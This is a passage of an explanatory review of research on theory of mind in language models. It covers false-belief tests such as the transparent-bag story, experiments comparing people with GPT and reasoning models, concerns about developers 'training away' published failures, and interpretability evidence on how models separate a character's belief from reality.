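Hu and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to two meanings of "having" theory of mind. A person sees somebody's action, A, and infers a mental state, M, by a computation, f. A model that reads about the same action infers a mental state, M′, by its own computation, f′. Having theory of mind can mean that the model's answer matches the person's (M = M′) or that its computation does (f = f′). The second claim is stronger, because different computations can give the same answer.

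They illustrate this with the mirror test, in which a researcher puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and shows it a mirror. If it touches its own forehead, that counts as evidence that it recognizes itself. Suppose an engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, and the robot passes the test. The engineer would be wrong to conclude that either the robot recognizes itself or the test is invalid for people, because the robot passed by following a rule that nobody supposes children use.

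The engineer's reasoning has the same form as Kosinski's dilemma, so the robot example shows that the dilemma leaves out a possibility. It does not show that GPT-4 is like the robot, because the engineer wrote the robot's rule and knows what it is, whereas nobody wrote GPT-4's.

Most of the evidence for theory of mind in models concerns their answers. For instance, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* that GPT-4 did better than adults on inferences involving six levels of mental states, of the type "I think that you believe that she knows". Most of the evidence against it comes from researchers who alter a test to find out whether the model reaches its answers as people do. Hu and colleagues point out that both sides can be right. GPT-4 may give the same answers as a six-year-old on Kosinski's stories but arrive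 at them differently.

The distinction settles only part of the dispute. GPT-3.5 answered the transparent-bag story wrongly, so it did not match people's answers there either. An observer could expose a similar failure in the robot by putting the red dot on somebody else and watching the robot touch its own forehead. Without looking inside a model, researchers can learn about its computation only from its answers to a wider range of questions.

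Psychologists also disagree about what computation people use to infer mental states. People may use a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, imagine what they would do themselves, or read mental states fairly directly from what they observe. Keller and Eisenmann add that theory of mind varies with people's culture and neurology, and that a model might express it in another way. A model whose computation differs from a typical adult's could still have theory of mind.

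Kosinski's claims go beyond the answers that models give. He told Dolan (2025), in *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability*, that a model has to represent the psychological processes behind language to predict it. To critics who call this "mere" pattern recognition, he replies that human intelligence may be pattern recognition too. That is a fair reply to the word "mere", but it leaves open which patterns a model has learned. A model should cope with a glass jar or a hole in the bag if it has learned how seeing leads to believing, but it may not if it has learned how Sally-Anne stories usually end.

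## Why models fail, how people do, and how newer models score

To know what is in a clear container, a person has to be able to see through it, look at it and recognize what she sees. A model could get the story wrong by missing any of these steps. To find out which step models miss, Pi and colleagues took the 14 transparent-container stories from Shapira and colleagues' set and wrote versions that each spell out one step. In one story, Anna finds a container of ice cream labeled "jam" and is delighted. The model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam.

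GPT-4 and the chat version of GPT-3.5 answered every version, and guessing would again score 50%.

| What the story says | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the transparent container | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
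| She reads, looks and "recognizes what is inside" | 54% | 90% |
| She reads, looks and "recognizes what it says" | not tested | 27% |
| She reads, looks and "visualizes what is inside" | not tested | 56% |

The scores for "see-through" and "anyone can see inside" count against Kosinski's regatta objection. A child who fails a question because she doesn't know what a regatta is should do better once someone explains the word. Pi and colleagues explained "transparent" in two ways, and neither model improved. The models may have needed other information as well as the explanation, but not knowing the word cannot be the whole problem.

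Both models did better when the story said that Anna looks at the container, though they still chose the label more than half the time. GPT-4 did well only when the story said that she recognizes the contents, solving 11 of the 14 stories by a measure similar to Kosinski's.

The last two rows of the table are controls that Pi and colleagues added afterwards. One tested whether the extra sentence helped only because it put more words between the label and the question. A sentence of the same length about recognizing the label raised GPT-4's score to just 27%. The other tested whether any mention of Anna's mind would help, and "visualizes" did help somewhat. This control is imperfect, because somebody who has just read "jam" might well visualize jam.

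Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 fails to infer that a person who looks at a transparent container will recognize what is in it. The scores fit that conclusion, but the added sentence that helped most, that Anna recognizes the contents, nearly states the answer, so the model no longer has to infer what she knows. GPT-4's 90% score with that sentence shows that it can use a statement about someone's knowledge to overrule a false label, so it was not simply repeating labels.

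GPT-3.5 scored 54% with the same help, so its failures must have had a further cause. This makes Ullman's harsh verdict easier to defend for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4.

Pi and colleagues also misapply one of Ullman's numbers. They compare their question about what Anna loves eating with his 95% for the label, but that figure came from asking what Sam believes. When he asked what Sam loves eating, the model he tested was much closer to evenly split. The label's lead in the new experiment is therefore larger than the one Ullman found on that question.

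### Is the missing step part of theory of mind?

Keller and Eisenmann interpret the experiment as evidence that models lack information about the physical world, not that they fail to represent beliefs. A language model has never seen a transparent bag, so it may not infer what a person would see through one. But the version of the story in which anyone can see inside supplies that information, and it made no difference, while the sentences that helped were about Anna.

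Pi and colleagues call the missing inferences "arguably crucial parts of a Theory of Mind". This seems right for the inference from looking to knowing. The original cat story depends on the same connection: John doesn't know where the cat is because he did not see Mark move it. A model that infers ignorance from not seeing, but does not infer knowledge from seeing, has learned only half of how perception leads to belief.

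Working out what someone can learn by looking into a transparent container depends partly on ordinary knowledge about objects. People can tell popcorn from chocolate through clear plastic but may not be able to tell salt from sugar. A model that got only the salt story wrong would be making a mistake about how recognizable salt is.

The wording of the stories could also mislead a model. Hu and colleagues point out that a child watching puppets can ignore the label, but a reader assumes a writer mentions a label for a reason. In one of Shapira and colleagues' stories, a hard drive full of audio files is "confusingly" labelled "video files". An engineer finds the drive, and her boss tells her to ignore the label. Hu and colleagues argue that words like "yet" and "confusingly" lead readers to expect somebody to be confused. Chatbots may give such hints too much weight because developers train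 them to be cooperative.

This is plausible, but Hu and colleagues do not test it by deleting the words and asking again. More broadly, they advise researchers to state a test's auxiliary demands, such as knowing what "transparent" means, and to add controls for them. Developmental psychologists have found some theory of mind in younger children by reducing the tasks' other demands. Hu and colleagues also want researchers to measure how people do on the same stories.

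### How people do on the altered stories

Ullman assumed that his changes would not matter to anyone with theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues tested that assumption on 757 people in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024).

They ran the experiment because a reviewer had complained that their first draft stayed too close to the standard stories. Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* includes the reviewer's example. Anna leaves her purse with Beth, who thinks about moving the concert tickets while Anna is away but moves them only after Anna returns. GPT-4 answered that Anna would look in the old pocket. The reviewer suspected that developmental psychologists who skimmed the story would make the same mistake.

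Strachan and colleagues wrote three transfer stories, about a cat, a carton of orange juice and some biscuits. Each had a standard version and four altered ones based on Ullman's changes. About 50 people read each of the 15 texts, and each person read only one, so nobody could get tired or learn the pattern. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, an open model from Meta, answered each text 15 times.

| Change to the story | People | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
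|---|---|---|
| Transparent containers | mostly failed | failed |
| Object "on" the containers | mostly failed | failed |
| The mover tells the character | did better | failed |
| Question about the mover | did better | not among their reported failures |

Llama 2 did about as badly as the GPT models, except that it consistently passed the question about the mover. Strachan and colleagues show the exact scores only in a chart. People also made mistakes, but Hu and colleagues note that the models did significantly worse, so either finding could be emphasized.

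The people who "failed" probably did not make a mistake. The stories keep Kosinski's ambiguous sentence saying that the character does not know what happened, so it was sensible to predict that Lucy would look for the juice where she left it. Strachan and colleagues observe that people had trouble only when the character could learn the truth after coming back into the room.

The story in which somebody tells the character about the move allows a better comparison between people and models, because people did well on it and the GPT models did not. The evidence is still mixed, since GPT-4 scored 83% on Shapira and colleagues' version of this change.

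None of this shows how people would do on the transparent bag. Pi and colleagues say Strachan and colleagues found that people struggle with it, but that experiment used only transfer stories.

People also make mistakes on simpler stories. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 open models with 613 people who each completed one story. The character either saw somebody move an object or was away at the time. People gave the right answer 83% of the time, and the best models did so 74.5% of the time. Whether the character had seen the move affected people's answers much more than any model's.

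Trott and colleagues also found that both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief when the last sentence began "John thinks" rather than "John looks". This supports Kosinski's suspicion that a word like "believes" hints at the answer. It may help explain why GPT-3.5 favored "chocolate" much more strongly when Ullman asked what Sam believes.

### Reasoning models on new versions of the stories

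A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a chain of thought before it answers. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested four reasoning models on new stories based on Ullman's changes. In their version of the transparent bag story, Jake finds a box labelled "nike shoes". The box is made of see-through cardboard and contains children's toys.

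Each story had two questions, and full marks required a correct answer with a correct explanation. A model got half marks if its explanation was nearly correct or if it corrected itself later. The table shows the total marks for the two questions.

| Story | Claude | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok-3-mini | Claude, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See-through shoe box | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
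| Driver who cannot read a road sign | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| A friend tells Jake what is in the box | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Jake filled and labelled the box himself | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Flower moved from a clear bag to an aquarium | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flower "on" a chest, then "on" a suitcase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lin calls Adu about moving the flower | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Total out of 14 | 10 | 9.5 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

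Claude, GPT-5 and R1 got full marks on the question of what Jake believes is in the see-through box. Claude with its reasoning turned off and Grok-3-mini got half marks.

When Jake had filled the box himself, Claude without reasoning first answered "Nike shoes", saying the label would "override his memory". It changed its answer when asked why. The researchers asked only GPT-5 and Claude without reasoning this extra question, and graded the other models on the reasoning they had already written. Claude without reasoning still scored lower, even with a second chance to answer.

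De Haan and colleagues think the two flower stories are hard because a reader has to picture the room. A simpler explanation is that both are ambiguous in the same way as the stories people found hard. Neither includes a sentence in which Adu looks around when he returns, although Ullman's own story about the cat on top of the containers has a similar sentence.

In the summary of its reasoning about the flower on the chest, Claude called the story "a classic false belief task". This could mean it matched the story to a familiar pattern. But it also gave Adu's ignorance, which the story states, as the reason for its answer.

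Outside the flower stories, the reasoning models got most of the marks, including full marks for the phone call. Like the people in Strachan and colleagues' experiment, they did badly only where the character would have to notice something on returning. With only one story of each type, however, a single answer could change the comparison. De Haan and colleagues also wrote a story asking about the person who moved the flower, but they report no scores for it.

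They conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable but doesn't give them a new kind of ability. Some of their evidence comes from 2025 results by Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues on slightly older models. On FANToM, a test about conversations that some characters miss, a model gets credit only if it answers every question about a conversation correctly. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 44%, compared with 11% for GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering.

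Results are less encouraging on ParaphrasedToMi, a set of reworded stories like the Sally-Anne test. The "effort" setting controls how much a model reasons.

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% |
| o1, high effort | 97% | 49% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

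On this test, o1-preview got every false-belief question right but nearly two-thirds of the true-belief questions wrong, as if it treated characters as mistaken by default. More reasoning effort made o3-mini much better on false beliefs and much worse on true ones, so its average stayed at 64%. The same change slightly improved o1's true-belief score. In some of these models, then, reasoning mostly changed which mistakes they made.

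Pang and colleagues had predicted that models trained on theory-of-mind tasks would attribute false beliefs to characters who have none. The scores fit that prediction, although a model might also learn from other puzzles to expect a trick.

Children make a similar mistake. William Fabricius and colleagues reported in 2010 that many children between four and six pass false-belief tasks but get true-belief stories wrong. Huemer and colleagues, who studied this mistake in 2023, call it a "knowledge error". Fabricius and colleagues proposed that these children follow a rule that someone who can't see an object doesn't know where it is and so will get it wrong. If this proposal is right, some five-year-olds pass the classic tests by using a shortcut. Kosinski raised this possibility when he argued that a hidden pattern in the tests would cast doubt on research with children too.

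The newest model in any of these experiments is GPT-5, from August 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-5 has also done well on a test that does not use stories, where remembering how Sally-Anne stories end would not have helped it. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had it play a version of rock-paper-scissors against programs that planned to different depths. It adjusted its play to each opponent and did better than people.

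### Training away and evidence from inside models

Higher scores on Ullman's stories could also come from what Hu and colleagues call "training away," in which developers update a model on published failures without changing how it solves such problems. In their version of Ullman's multiplication example, a machine adds each problem it gets wrong to its list, so it makes fewer mistakes without learning to multiply.

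De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories to avoid this problem, but their box of toys with a shoe label is still so similar to Ullman's bag of popcorn with a chocolate label that a model trained on his paper could benefit. Wrong answers to the flower stories are some evidence that models were not thoroughly trained in this way, because a model that had learned Ullman's expected answers should have got them right. Hu and colleagues recommend testing open models that nobody updates after release.

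Researchers can also examine the computation inside open models. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) did this in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models*, using models from three families, the largest with 32 billion parameters. In one of their stories, Anna paints a cup blue and Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The model has to complete "Carol thinks the cup is". The researchers varied the order of the sentences so that a model could not succeed by repeating the last color.

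They then copied a small part of a model's internal activity from one story into another and checked whether the answer changed. One part held the color regardless of whether the question was about a belief or reality. Another part, at the question, determined whether the model reported the belief or reality. When the model had to infer a belief from what a character saw, changing whom she saw changed the answer in 99% of cases.

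This supports, more directly than a test score does, the claim that models can keep a character's belief separate from the facts and base it on what she saw. It does not show whether people do it the same way, and Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the internal states count as beliefs. Their stories also state who saw whom, whereas in the transparent-bag story the model has to infer that Sam sees the popcorn and knows what it is.
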